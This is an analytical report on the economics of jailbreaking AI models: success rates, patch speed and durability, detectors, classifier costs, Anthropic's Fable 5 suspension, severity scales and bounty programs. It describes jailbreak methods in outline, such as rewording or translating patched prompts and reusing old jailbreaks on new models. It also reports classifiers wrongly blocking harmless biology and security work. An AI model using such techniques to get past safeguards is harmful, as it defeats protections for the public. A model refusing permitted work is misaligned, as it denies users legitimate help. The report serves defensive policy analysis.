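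The July prices do not cover the models released in the autumn. FAR.AI plans to add new models as they appear, while Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* already has results for several from November. The tracker reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%, respectively.

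If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 71 tries on average to get chemical weapons help from GPT-6.2 Astra and 18 from Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are for individual requests, so finding a universal jailbreak could take much longer. The results suggest that OpenAI's model is still harder to jailbreak than Google's. Gray Swan does not convert the rates into dollars, and the results cannot show whether jailbreaking Google's models has become more expensive since FAR.AI estimated the cost at $278.

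## How fast jailbreaks are patched and how long patches hold

A jailbreak that costs $58 to find is cheap if it works for six months, but much less so if the company blocks it the same afternoon. Its value to an attacker depends on four periods. The time to report runs from the jailbreak's discovery until the company learns of it, and the time to patch runs from then until the company has a fix in place. Patch lifetime runs from the fix until a variant of the jailbreak gets past it. The fourth period is the usable life of an unpatched jailbreak, which ends only when the company retires the model or happens to change it in a way that breaks the jailbreak.

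No AI developer publishes systematic figures on how quickly it patches jailbreaks or how long the patches hold. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that neither policymakers nor the public could tell how quickly companies were responding to jailbreaks, and that companies set their own timetables for fixes. The available evidence comes from researchers who retested old prompts, reports released with new models, and a few individual cases.

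| Period | Best public evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery to report | Almost none, since usually only the finder knows the starting date | Unknown |
| Report to patch | Testing of GPT-5.6 before its launch | At most 36 days |
| Patch to next working variant | Rewording tests on GPT-3.5, and repeated attacks by AISI | Fewer than ten tries, or often a few hours of expert work |
| Life of an unpatched jailbreak | Forum records from 2023, and a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Months, with no limit for downloaded models |

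### The 2023 retests

Shen and colleagues tried the same jailbreak prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023, using 55 prompts from the 11 largest families and 129 from smaller ones. The table shows the share of harmful questions each version answered.

| Version | No jailbreak | Large families: average | Large families: best prompt | Small families: average | Small families: best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
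| March 1 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 13 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 6 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

OpenAI's June update made almost no difference. After the November update, 39 of the 55 prompts from large families (70.9%) worked less than 10% of the time. DAN, one of the oldest of these families, had been public for 302 days by then. It seems to have gone unpatched for five to ten months, at least in the model versions available to developers, because the average success rate would probably have fallen further in June if OpenAI had already blocked it.

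Five prompts got answers to more than 95% of the questions on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them stayed online for more than 240 days. The study doesn't show whether that prompt kept working the whole time, because Shen and colleagues tested a few fixed versions of the models and did not try it every week on the ChatGPT website.

Posting dates don't reliably show when a prompt was patched. Six of the 11 large families stopped appearing before the November 6 update, one as early as May, while the other five kept appearing after it. The six may have stopped appearing early because OpenAI patched the ChatGPT website before the versions for developers, or because users lost interest in some of the prompts. People who kept posting the other five may not have noticed that their prompts had stopped working.

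There is some evidence that jailbreakers reacted quickly to updates. The average length of their prompts peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI introduced versions of ChatGPT with stronger security. They may have been adding text to get around the new safeguards. But longer prompts did not work significantly better in the tests, so the extra text may not have helped.

### Patching a text and patching a method

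A company can patch a jailbreak by blocking its text or by blocking the method behind it. Attackers can get around the first kind of patch by rewording the prompt, but they need a new method to get around the second.

OpenAI's November update seems to have mostly blocked specific jailbreak prompts. When Shen and colleagues attached one of the blocked prompts to a harmless question, such as what 1 plus 1 is, the model still refused, apparently because of the prompt and not the question. This also explains why the jailbreaks had a lower average success rate than plain questions, at 10.3% compared with 41.6%.

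The researchers then changed 1% of the words in the best prompt, which raised its success rate from 47.7% to 51.7%. Changing 5% raised it to 77.8%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%. Using software to rephrase or translate the prompts raised the best success rate to between 60% and 71.4%.

On average, the researchers needed fewer than ten rewordings to improve a patched prompt's score, and fewer than four for the most effective prompts. Any improvement counted, even a small one such as from 5% to 6%. Still, someone willing to try several prompts in several wordings could probably have found a working one within an hour.

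The patch did hold much better against people who copied a typical prompt and made one quick change. Changing 5% of the words gave the best average success rate after rewording, 38.8%, which was far below the 68.5% from March and slightly below the rate for plain questions. Changing 10% lowered the average to 27.9%, presumably because the heavier changes spoiled some of the prompts.

OpenAI also missed some obscure prompts. Three from the small families still worked more than 80% of the time in November, two of them from Discord and one from FlowGPT.

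Blocking a method is harder because the company has to work out which features its variants share, and harmless requests may have those features too. Anthropic's patch for the Fable 5 bypass also blocked some ordinary coding requests.

### Votes and ageing detectors

In principle, the votes on JailbreakChat should show when each prompt stopped working, since users could change their votes later. *JailbreaksOverTime* used 188 archived copies of the site's list from February 26 to December 27, 2023, to track the votes for 76 jailbreaks. The most popular prompts changed over the year as newer ones attracted votes.

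But the votes do not show when a prompt was patched. A vote cast in March would still count in December, even if the user never returned to the site. A prompt could lose its lead because it had stopped working or because a newer one had become fashionable. Some days also had no archived copy, so the researchers estimated the missing totals from the copies before and after.

The researchers used the votes to simulate what a company might see each day, drawing ten jailbreaks for every day of the period. Half the time they favoured prompts with the most votes, which a beginner would be likely to find first, and otherwise they favoured those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. They attached a different harmful request to each jailbreak, which gave them about 3,000 examples.

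The researchers added about 900 jailbreaks from the forum data that Shen and colleagues had collected, along with 19,650 harmless requests from real conversations with chatbots. After removing duplicates, they had 2,674 prompts that forum users had labelled as jailbreaks, but they kept only about a third. Many of the others were role-play scenarios written for a single purpose, mostly sexual, and could not be used for arbitrary harmful requests.

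The researchers trained a classifier on the first month of data to detect jailbreaks, then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose about 27-fold, from 0.2% to 5.5%. A company that never updated its detector would therefore still have blocked most of these attacks, but far more would have gotten through than at the start.

Regular retraining recovered nearly all of this loss. In the main comparison, the researchers set each detector to block one in 1,000 harmless requests. The unchanged detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while one retrained every week missed 0.3%.

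The weekly retraining needed no human labels. Each week the detector labelled the new requests itself, and the researchers trained it on those labels. It did as well as a detector trained on human labels because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Most of each week's attacks were similar enough to earlier ones for the existing detector to recognise them, and it could learn from the small differences.

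Retraining the detector on its own labels worked less well when it started with one week of human-labelled examples instead of a month. With a limit of three blocked requests per 1,000 harmless ones, the detector caught 95.5% of jailbreaks without retraining, 97.3% when retrained weekly on its own labels, and 95.6% when retrained monthly on them. With human labels, it caught 99.8% on either schedule. A company that saves on labelling therefore has to start with more examples and update more often.

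The results are probably too optimistic for real traffic. The 3,000 simulated examples came from at most 76 texts, so many were familiar jailbreaks with new requests attached. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. The rewording tests on GPT-3.5 suggest that attackers who do try can often defeat a safeguard that relies on recognizing familiar wording.

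### Learning from one example

A company can use a single report of a jailbreak to prepare for variants it has not seen yet. A language model writes many jailbreaks similar to the reported one, and the company uses these to train its defences. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of doing this and found that retraining a classifier that screens users' requests worked best.

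Given one example of each attack strategy, this classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of less familiar variants by a factor of more than 15. For example, an attack that had worked 48% of the time would work less than 0.2% of the time in the first case and less than 3.2% in the second. This suggests that a company can patch an attack method, not just the prompt reported, after a single report.

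The less familiar variants are the better test of how long a patch will last, because an attacker whose jailbreak stops working will try something different. But these variants came from a fixed set of attacks, and someone who can query the new classifier for days may find a variant outside that set.

*JailbreaksOverTime* later tested a regularly retrained detector on two kinds of automated attack that were absent from its training data. The detector caught only 10% of the successful attacks of one kind and 14% of the other. This suggests that retraining on past jailbreaks gives little protection against a truly new method, though it was not a direct test of rapid response, which needs at least one example to begin with.

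The researchers also built a monitor to find new methods without waiting for a report. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the user's request and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the model answers enough of them, the monitor flags the prompt as a universal jailbreak. It caught 51% of the successful attacks of one unfamiliar kind and 79% of the other.

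The monitor did worse than the detector on the ordinary jailbreaks in the data, missing 4.1% of the successful ones when set to flag 1% of harmless requests. It is probably most useful for showing suspicious prompts to staff, who can then add new examples to the detector's training data. A company that did this could start working on a patch even if the finder never reported the jailbreak.

Google has said that fixing jailbreaks needs "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods can block a whole class of attacks from a few examples. How quickly a company can fix a jailbreak probably depends on which safeguard it changes. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its refusal training can lag months behind the latest attacks. A separate classifier is much smaller, and a company can update it every week.

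### Fixes before a launch

The best-documented recent fixes are for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released on July 9, 2026. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private organisations began testing the safeguards on June 3, and OpenAI fixed every problem they found before the launch, so each fix took at most 36 days.

AISI tested the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, over several rounds, and OpenAI changed the system in response to the universal jailbreaks AISI reported. Some of these jailbreaks worked for long tasks in which the model worked alone to find software flaws and develop attacks, and seemed to leave its hacking ability intact.

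OpenAI has not published dates for the individual reports and fixes. It says only that, by the launch, it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks AISI had reported. It makes a stronger claim about the private testers' findings, which it says it fixed completely.

The rounds also give some evidence of how long patches hold. After each set of changes, AISI's experts could still find a universal jailbreak, often within hours. But unlike ordinary attackers, they knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, could read the reasoning of the automated monitor that checks the model's answers, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Without this information, they would probably have taken longer to find the next variant.

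OpenAI tested one patch in more detail, using the best universal jailbreak from an automated search that took more than 700,000 GPU hours. It tried the jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the original safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time. This fell to zero after OpenAI made further changes.

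The zero applies only to that attack. OpenAI did not report how the new safeguards did against reworded versions, so it is unclear whether they block the method or only the original wording. AISI expected similar jailbreaks to turn up, which suggests it did not think OpenAI had removed the underlying weakness.

In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not say who found it or when OpenAI fixed it. It may have been one of the jailbreaks that AISI found before the launch, in which case OpenAI had worked on a fix by July 9. If someone found it later, nobody has published the date of a fix.

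Even an announced fix can be hard to confirm, as AISI found after OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's universal jailbreak had also worked in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

AISI has worked with companies in this way for several years. Davies said that his team had found attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's classifiers, reported them, and worked with both companies on fixes. He expected attacks to keep getting more sophisticated where attackers are determined enough.

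These repeated fixes have not stopped AISI's experts, but they may have slowed them down. If patches contributed to the 40-fold increase in the time AISI needed, they were useful even though each lasted only a short time, because fewer people have the skill and patience to spend seven hours on an attack.

### Jailbreaks that outlive the model

Companies sometimes release a new model without fixing jailbreaks that worked on the old one. On May 11, 2026, FAR.AI published its results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *Security Stress Test*. The model refused every harmful request when the researchers asked plainly, but it answered all of them when they used a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2.

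DeepSeek released V3.2 in late 2025, so the jailbreak had probably been public for several months. The researchers estimated that using it took an attacker about 15 minutes. Two other attacks, which worked on 99.6% of requests, took about 45 minutes and two and a half hours. Because the old jailbreak had not been patched, an attacker saved at least half an hour and did not need to know how to develop a new one.

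FAR.AI tested the model through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added a classifier to recognise the jailbreak. The result suggests that DeepSeek had not added one, or that it did not work. Possibly nobody had told DeepSeek about the jailbreak, although it was public. Even a reported jailbreak may not get a substantive response. When Barton-Cooper reported one to SpaceXAI in October 2025, the company sent only an automated reply.

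V4-Pro is also an open-weight model, so DeepSeek cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. A jailbreak for one of these copies will work for as long as anyone runs it. This is one reason to expect a large security gap between open and closed models. According to a summary of a December 2025 talk by Davies, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise, though an attacker who can alter a model directly may not need a jailbreak.

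Known jailbreaks can also keep working from one closed model to the next. 0DIN found 91 jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 130 that worked on Opus 4.7. If the 91 were all among the 130, 70% of the old jailbreaks still worked on the newer model. Far fewer worked on Fable 5, though that test ended early. A new model can therefore block most known jailbreaks or leave most of them working, depending on what the company changed.

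### How often an attacker has a working jailbreak

The four periods matter together. Suppose a company takes *R* days to learn of a jailbreak and *P* days to patch it, and attackers need another *V* days to find a variant that works. If this cycle repeats, a jailbreak is available for the following share of the time:

share = (*R* + *P*) ÷ (*R* + *P* + *V*)

In a hypothetical case, a company learns of each jailbreak after 5 days and patches it 15 days later, and attackers find a new variant 2 days after each patch. Attackers then have a working jailbreak 20 days out of every 22, or 91% of the time. Patching in one day instead of 15 would lower this to 6 days out of every 8, or 75%.

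A better patch could help more than a faster one. If the company still took 15 days to patch the method but blocked it so well that attackers needed 40 days to find a variant, the attackers would have a working jailbreak a third of the time (20 ÷ 60). With a patch that was both faster and better, the share would be 13% (6 ÷ 46).

AISI's results suggest that *V* can be less than a day for experts with inside information. Even if a company learned of every jailbreak immediately and patched it within a day, these attackers would have a working one more than half the time. *V* should be much longer for people without that skill and access, but nobody has measured it in days on a current model.

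The calculation also assumes that attackers have only one method. If five unrelated methods were each available a third of the time, at least one would be available about 87% of the time (1 − (2/3)⁵). So the number of separate methods that work on a model matters, as well as how long each one lasts.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to collect reports and publish, for each model, the number of jailbreaks, their severity and how long they took to fix. Those figures would give outsiders a good estimate of *P*. To estimate *V*, someone would also have to retest each patch regularly with new variants. Shen and colleagues did this once, for GPT-3.5.

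## What safeguards cost the companies that run them

Stronger safeguards take computing power and staff time, and they frustrate customers by refusing some harmless requests. Judging by the detailed figures Anthropic has published for its classifiers, computing now appears to be a minor expense and false refusals the bigger problem, especially in biology and cybersecurity, where harmless and harmful requests often look alike.

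### Computing costs

Anthropic tested its 2025 classifiers on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The lower figure is a poor guide to what a skilled person could achieve, because the prompts were fixed in advance and people adapt, as four teams did in the public challenge that February.

The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. A company that spent $1 billion a year on answering requests would have paid another $237 million for this protection.

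Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 version removed most of that expense by using the costly classifier on only a small share of traffic. A much cheaper check, called a linear probe, runs on every exchange first. While a model writes an answer, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. The probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks.

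The probe needs very little extra computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. For one mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

If the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier and combines the two scores to decide whether to block it. The system sent about 5.5% of exchanges in real traffic to the second classifier.

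If running the separate classifier on all traffic costs 1 unit, an earlier two-stage version cost about 0.43 units. Checking everything with a smaller classifier cost 0.33, and passing about 10% of exchanges to the separate classifier added 0.10. Using a nearly free probe that passes on 5.5% of exchanges reduces the total to about 0.055 units, or about an eighth of the earlier version's cost. Anthropic had also cut the cost of running the separate classifier to about a third.

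| Version | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Requests blocked per million |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 730 |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 380 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 360 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 500 |

Cunningham and colleagues put the overall saving at about fortyfold, but that figure compares the production system with the most expensive of the earlier versions. The saving compared with separate classifiers was about 29-fold. If those classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the production system would add about 0.8%, or $8 million a year for the company in the example. This estimate is rough because the classifiers guarded different models.

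### Harmless requests blocked

In its 2025 test, Anthropic also compared refusals in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. If Claude had already been refusing 2% of conversations, for example, chance alone could have shifted the difference by about half a percentage point in either direction.

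Cunningham and colleagues measured the production system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic starting December 1, 2025. The system recorded what it would have blocked without blocking anything. It flagged 500 requests per million, compared with 3,800 at the 2025 rate.

That comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design, it blocked only 730 requests per million, so the like-for-like reduction was about a third. Attackers found fewer serious weaknesses in the production system than in the two-stage system before it, but the production system also blocked more requests.

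If a classifier blocks 500 of every million requests, it would block at most about 500 of every million harmless requests by mistake, since some of the blocked requests may be harmful. Suppose 50 of every million requests are real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the classifier stops 48 of them. The other 452 blocked requests would be harmless, so about 90% of the blocks would be mistakes, even though the classifier sorted more than 99.9% of all requests correctly.

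For an average user, this is a small nuisance. Someone who sends 20 requests a day would have about four blocked in a year, compared with 28 at the 2025 rate. But the blocks probably aren't spread evenly. These classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a toxicologist will probably be blocked far more often than a novelist.

Monitoring can tolerate more mistakes than blocking, because a false alarm does not interrupt the user. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic asks Claude for a short safety assessment of each conversation right after it responds. This takes little extra computation because the processed conversation is still in memory. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the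 high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

Even so, 1% of a million harmless conversations is 10,000 false alarms. At two minutes each, staff would need more than 330 hours to review them. Claude therefore gives each flagged conversation a priority score, so that reviewers can start with the most serious. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. However, the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it does not include harm that both overlooked. A jailbreak that persuades Claude to treat a request as innocent might also distort Claude's assessment of it.

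### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Safeguards can also determine whether a company can sell a model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners working on cyber defence. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards.

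The company released both models on June 9, 2026. Amazon's researchers then reported the bypass that got Fable 5 to point out software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government applied export controls to both models. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

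Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier. The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

This is Anthropic's account of what led to the controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also attributes them to the technique in the Amazon report, but 0DIN blamed Pliny's public claim to have jailbroken the model.

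The suspension began three days after Fable 5 became available and left customers without it for 19 days. Anthropic gave no figure for the lost sales, but they probably cost the company far more than training one classifier.

The company also took on new ongoing expenses. It promised government testers earlier access to some future models and their safeguards, and technical staff to work with the testers. It also promised dedicated joint research teams, substantial computing power, and round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks.

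### Whether the finding was serious

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tested less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. Anthropic said the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that Fable 5 had been blocking out of caution. It also said testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

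The government considered the finding serious enough to restrict the model at once. According to Park's (2026) summary of WIRED's reporting, *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, officials told Anthropic they would not approve the model's release until it blocked all jailbreaks. Security experts said this was technically impossible, and Anthropic had said at launch that probably no model could be made immune to jailbreaks. The government lifted the controls five days after Park's article, although Anthropic still expected people to find more jailbreaks.

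The bypass is arguably worrying even if these flaws were easy to find. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep the public from using the capabilities of a much more dangerous model. If a simple change of wording could get past them on easy flaws, the same wording might have worked on flaws that no weaker model could find. Testing weaker models on the report's examples cannot rule this out. That would require testing the bypass on much harder software, and Anthropic's account gives no results from such tests.

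The exploit code also complicates Anthropic's position. In a later description of its safeguards, Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk activity that Fable 5 should block, and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that standard, a safeguard failed, even if the code was of no use to an attacker with access to Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic has fairly strong evidence that the reported outputs were not dangerous, because anyone could have obtained them from other models. Its evidence that the technique could not have produced something worse is weaker. A government that expected the worst could reasonably have wanted more testing. But shutting down the model worldwide was a very expensive way to get that testing, and the published evidence does not show that the technique had given anyone a dangerous new ability.

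### The patch and the safety margin

According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique gets past the new classifier less than 1% of the time, and the answers it gets are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The company has not published how many more harmless coding requests the classifier blocks, so outsiders cannot compare the harm prevented with the work disrupted.

Even a small increase in false positives can matter to programmers, who often let a model work through many steps. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of steps, a 100-step task would have about a 39% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer, but from a weaker model than the one they chose.

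Some of these false refusals are deliberate. Anthropic sorts requests related to cybersecurity into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
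| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws | Allow, although mistakes occur |

The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) and blocks anything above 0.5. An attacker whose request scores 0.9 needs a disguise that lowers the score by at least 0.4. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.2, the disguise has to lower the score by at least 0.7, but the company also blocks every innocent request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

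This protection requires little extra computing, since the same classifier runs either way, but it hinders people who work in security. In June, the French technology site Developpez.com reported in *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* (2026) that security researchers were frustrated because simple tasks such as analysing code set off Fable 5's filters. Many of them were trying to find and fix flaws that attackers might use. Anthropic loses customers if these researchers switch to another model, and some flaws may go unfixed for longer if they wait or go without.

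### Relaxing the biology safeguards

The safety margin was even larger in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. The company's tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user significant help not available elsewhere. Harmless and harmful work can also be hard to tell apart. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

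A broad classifier was quicker to build than a precise one. Anthropic estimated that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, so it chose to release the model with the broad classifier and send people's biology questions to a less capable model.

On August 7, about eight weeks after launch, the company announced a more precise classifier. Staff had rewritten the rules for allowed and blocked content, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and produced new training data. They then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and risky research. In testing, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology requests to another model.

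If the mix of requests stayed the same and the new classifier caught everything it should have, roughly 850 of every 1,000 requests blocked at launch were harmless by Anthropic's later standard. Many were probably everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork.

Professional biologists gained much less. Fable 5 still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic does not consider it usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company proposes to give verified researchers more access, and its Life Sciences Verification Program already offers some professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. This avoids some false refusals, but it adds the work of checking who people are and the risk that an approved user turns out to be malicious.

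False refusals fell again in the autumn. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic said its safeguards were as strong as before. If they were, many of the earlier false refusals came from imprecise classifiers and were not necessary for security. The August update also supports this. But Anthropic made both claims about unchanged strength, and it has a commercial reason to reduce blocks.

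Independent tests can help only if they count both harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused, which FAR.AI's leaderboard does not do. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduced an index that rewards models for avoiding both mistakes, so a company could no longer score well just by blocking everything. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals withstand common jailbreak techniques. It may still miss weaknesses that only an expert with an unusual technique would find.

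### Deciding which jailbreaks to fix

A company with limited staff cannot treat every jailbreak as an emergency. After the suspension, Anthropic argued that companies did not know which findings to fix first and governments did not know when to intervene, because they had no common way to judge severity. To provide one for cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic is developing a draft scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

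A jailbreak's level, from 0 to 4, depends on the sum of its scores for what new abilities it gives the attacker (capability gain), how wide a range of tasks it works on (breadth), how easy it is to use in an attack (ease of weaponization) and how easy it is to obtain (discoverability). A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth.

Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If each step were a factor of five, one level 3 jailbreak would be as serious as 25 at level 1, so a team that could fix either one level 3 jailbreak or ten at level 1 in a week should fix the level 3 jailbreak. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. The bar for that class is very high. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks.

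Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the company had no quick way to fix the problem. Jailbreaks that are expensive to fix could therefore get higher priority, although a company trying to save money might prefer to fix them later.

A jailbreak's capability gain shrinks as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every security scanner can detect the flaw. A company could therefore save money by leaving some old jailbreaks unpatched, provided it keeps checking what freely available models can do.

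If Anthropic was right that the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new, the technique would also have rated 0. That rating would not have called for an urgent patch, let alone a worldwide suspension, and programmers might have avoided the extra false refusals. But it would have depended on the disputed assumption that the technique could not find anything harder. An early mistake about capability gain is especially serious because a zero there ends the scoring.

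Another difficulty is that a confidential jailbreak scores zero for discoverability, which can lower its priority. If somebody leaks it, the score rises immediately, but by then the company may have lost its best chance to fix it quietly. A company budgeting sensibly would consider how likely a leak is and how long a patch would take.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with three systems that security teams already use for ordinary software flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization helps an organisation decide how urgently to act, given its own circumstances.

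Companies can misdirect spending if they rank jailbreaks by severity alone. Suppose one jailbreak would cause 25 units of harm and has a 1% chance of being used, while another would cause 5 units and has a 20% chance. The expected harm is 0.25 units for the first and 1 unit for the second, so the less severe jailbreak should get attention first. Anthropic's scale partly accounts for likelihood of use by including ease of weaponization and discoverability, but it does not estimate the probability of an attack.

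The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system grades jailbreaks by how much capability an attacker gains, the jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. These closely match three of Anthropic's four factors. A common standard would make it harder for a company to choose a scale that favours its own models, but someone outside the companies would still have to check the scores.

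## Whether finders publish, report or keep a jailbreak

How long a jailbreak keeps working depends partly on what its finder does with it. The finder can post it online, report it to the developer, keep it for private use or sell it. This choice affects how many attackers get it and how soon the developer can start on a patch.

### What each choice pays

Posting a jailbreak can build the finder's reputation, which can lead to money. TIME put Pliny the Liberator on its 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. The investor Marc Andreessen gave Pliny an unconditional grant, and Pliny has since done short red-teaming contracts. Very few jailbreakers can expect this much, but the example probably encourages others to publish.

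Prize money does not always persuade finders to report their jailbreaks. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it also opened a $500,000 red-teaming challenge. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Pliny announced a jailbreak of the models on X instead of submitting it privately. A private report would have helped less than usual, because gpt-oss is open-weight and OpenAI cannot patch downloaded copies.

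Contests offer money and credit. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the new version of Gray Swan's arena has $300,000 in prizes for people who jailbreak leading companies' models.

A finder can also sell a jailbreak legally to a third party. 0DIN, owned by Firefox maker Mozilla, pays between $500 and $15,000 for weaknesses in widely used AI models. The top rate is for weaknesses that let an attacker steal a model's parameters. 0DIN's *Program Scope* listed $500 to $1,000 for an ordinary jailbreak in June 2026, although the October terms allow up to $5,000 for one rated highly severe.

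These prices reward work on the weaker models. Query fees for FAR.AI's software averaged $58 for each universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5, so even the lowest bounty would cover them more than eight times over. That bounty would fall far short of the $14,200 or more that the same search would cost against Claude Fable 5. Anyone trying to make a living from bounties would also need to keep finding new ideas, since 0DIN pays only for original jailbreaks, though for minor ones the second person to report the same jailbreak gets half the bounty and the third gets 20%.

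0DIN's terms give finders some protection. A finder can start by sending a summary, and within three business days 0DIN says whether the jailbreak qualifies and gives a likely price. The finder can then decide whether to hand over the details. By contrast, entrants to OpenAI's biology bounty have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to discuss what they find, before they know whether they will earn anything.

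After agreeing terms with the finder, 0DIN tries to contact the affected developer, which can ask for the full report. 0DIN publishes a jailbreak only when it decides that the weakness no longer matters for mainstream models, and it sets no deadline. In March 2026, 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* listed 61 published reports and 601 hidden ones, and offered paying customers "hundreds of days of early access". Many of the hidden jailbreaks may still work, which would be a good reason not to publish them. But 0DIN also has a commercial reason to keep them hidden, because customers would not pay for reports that anyone could read.

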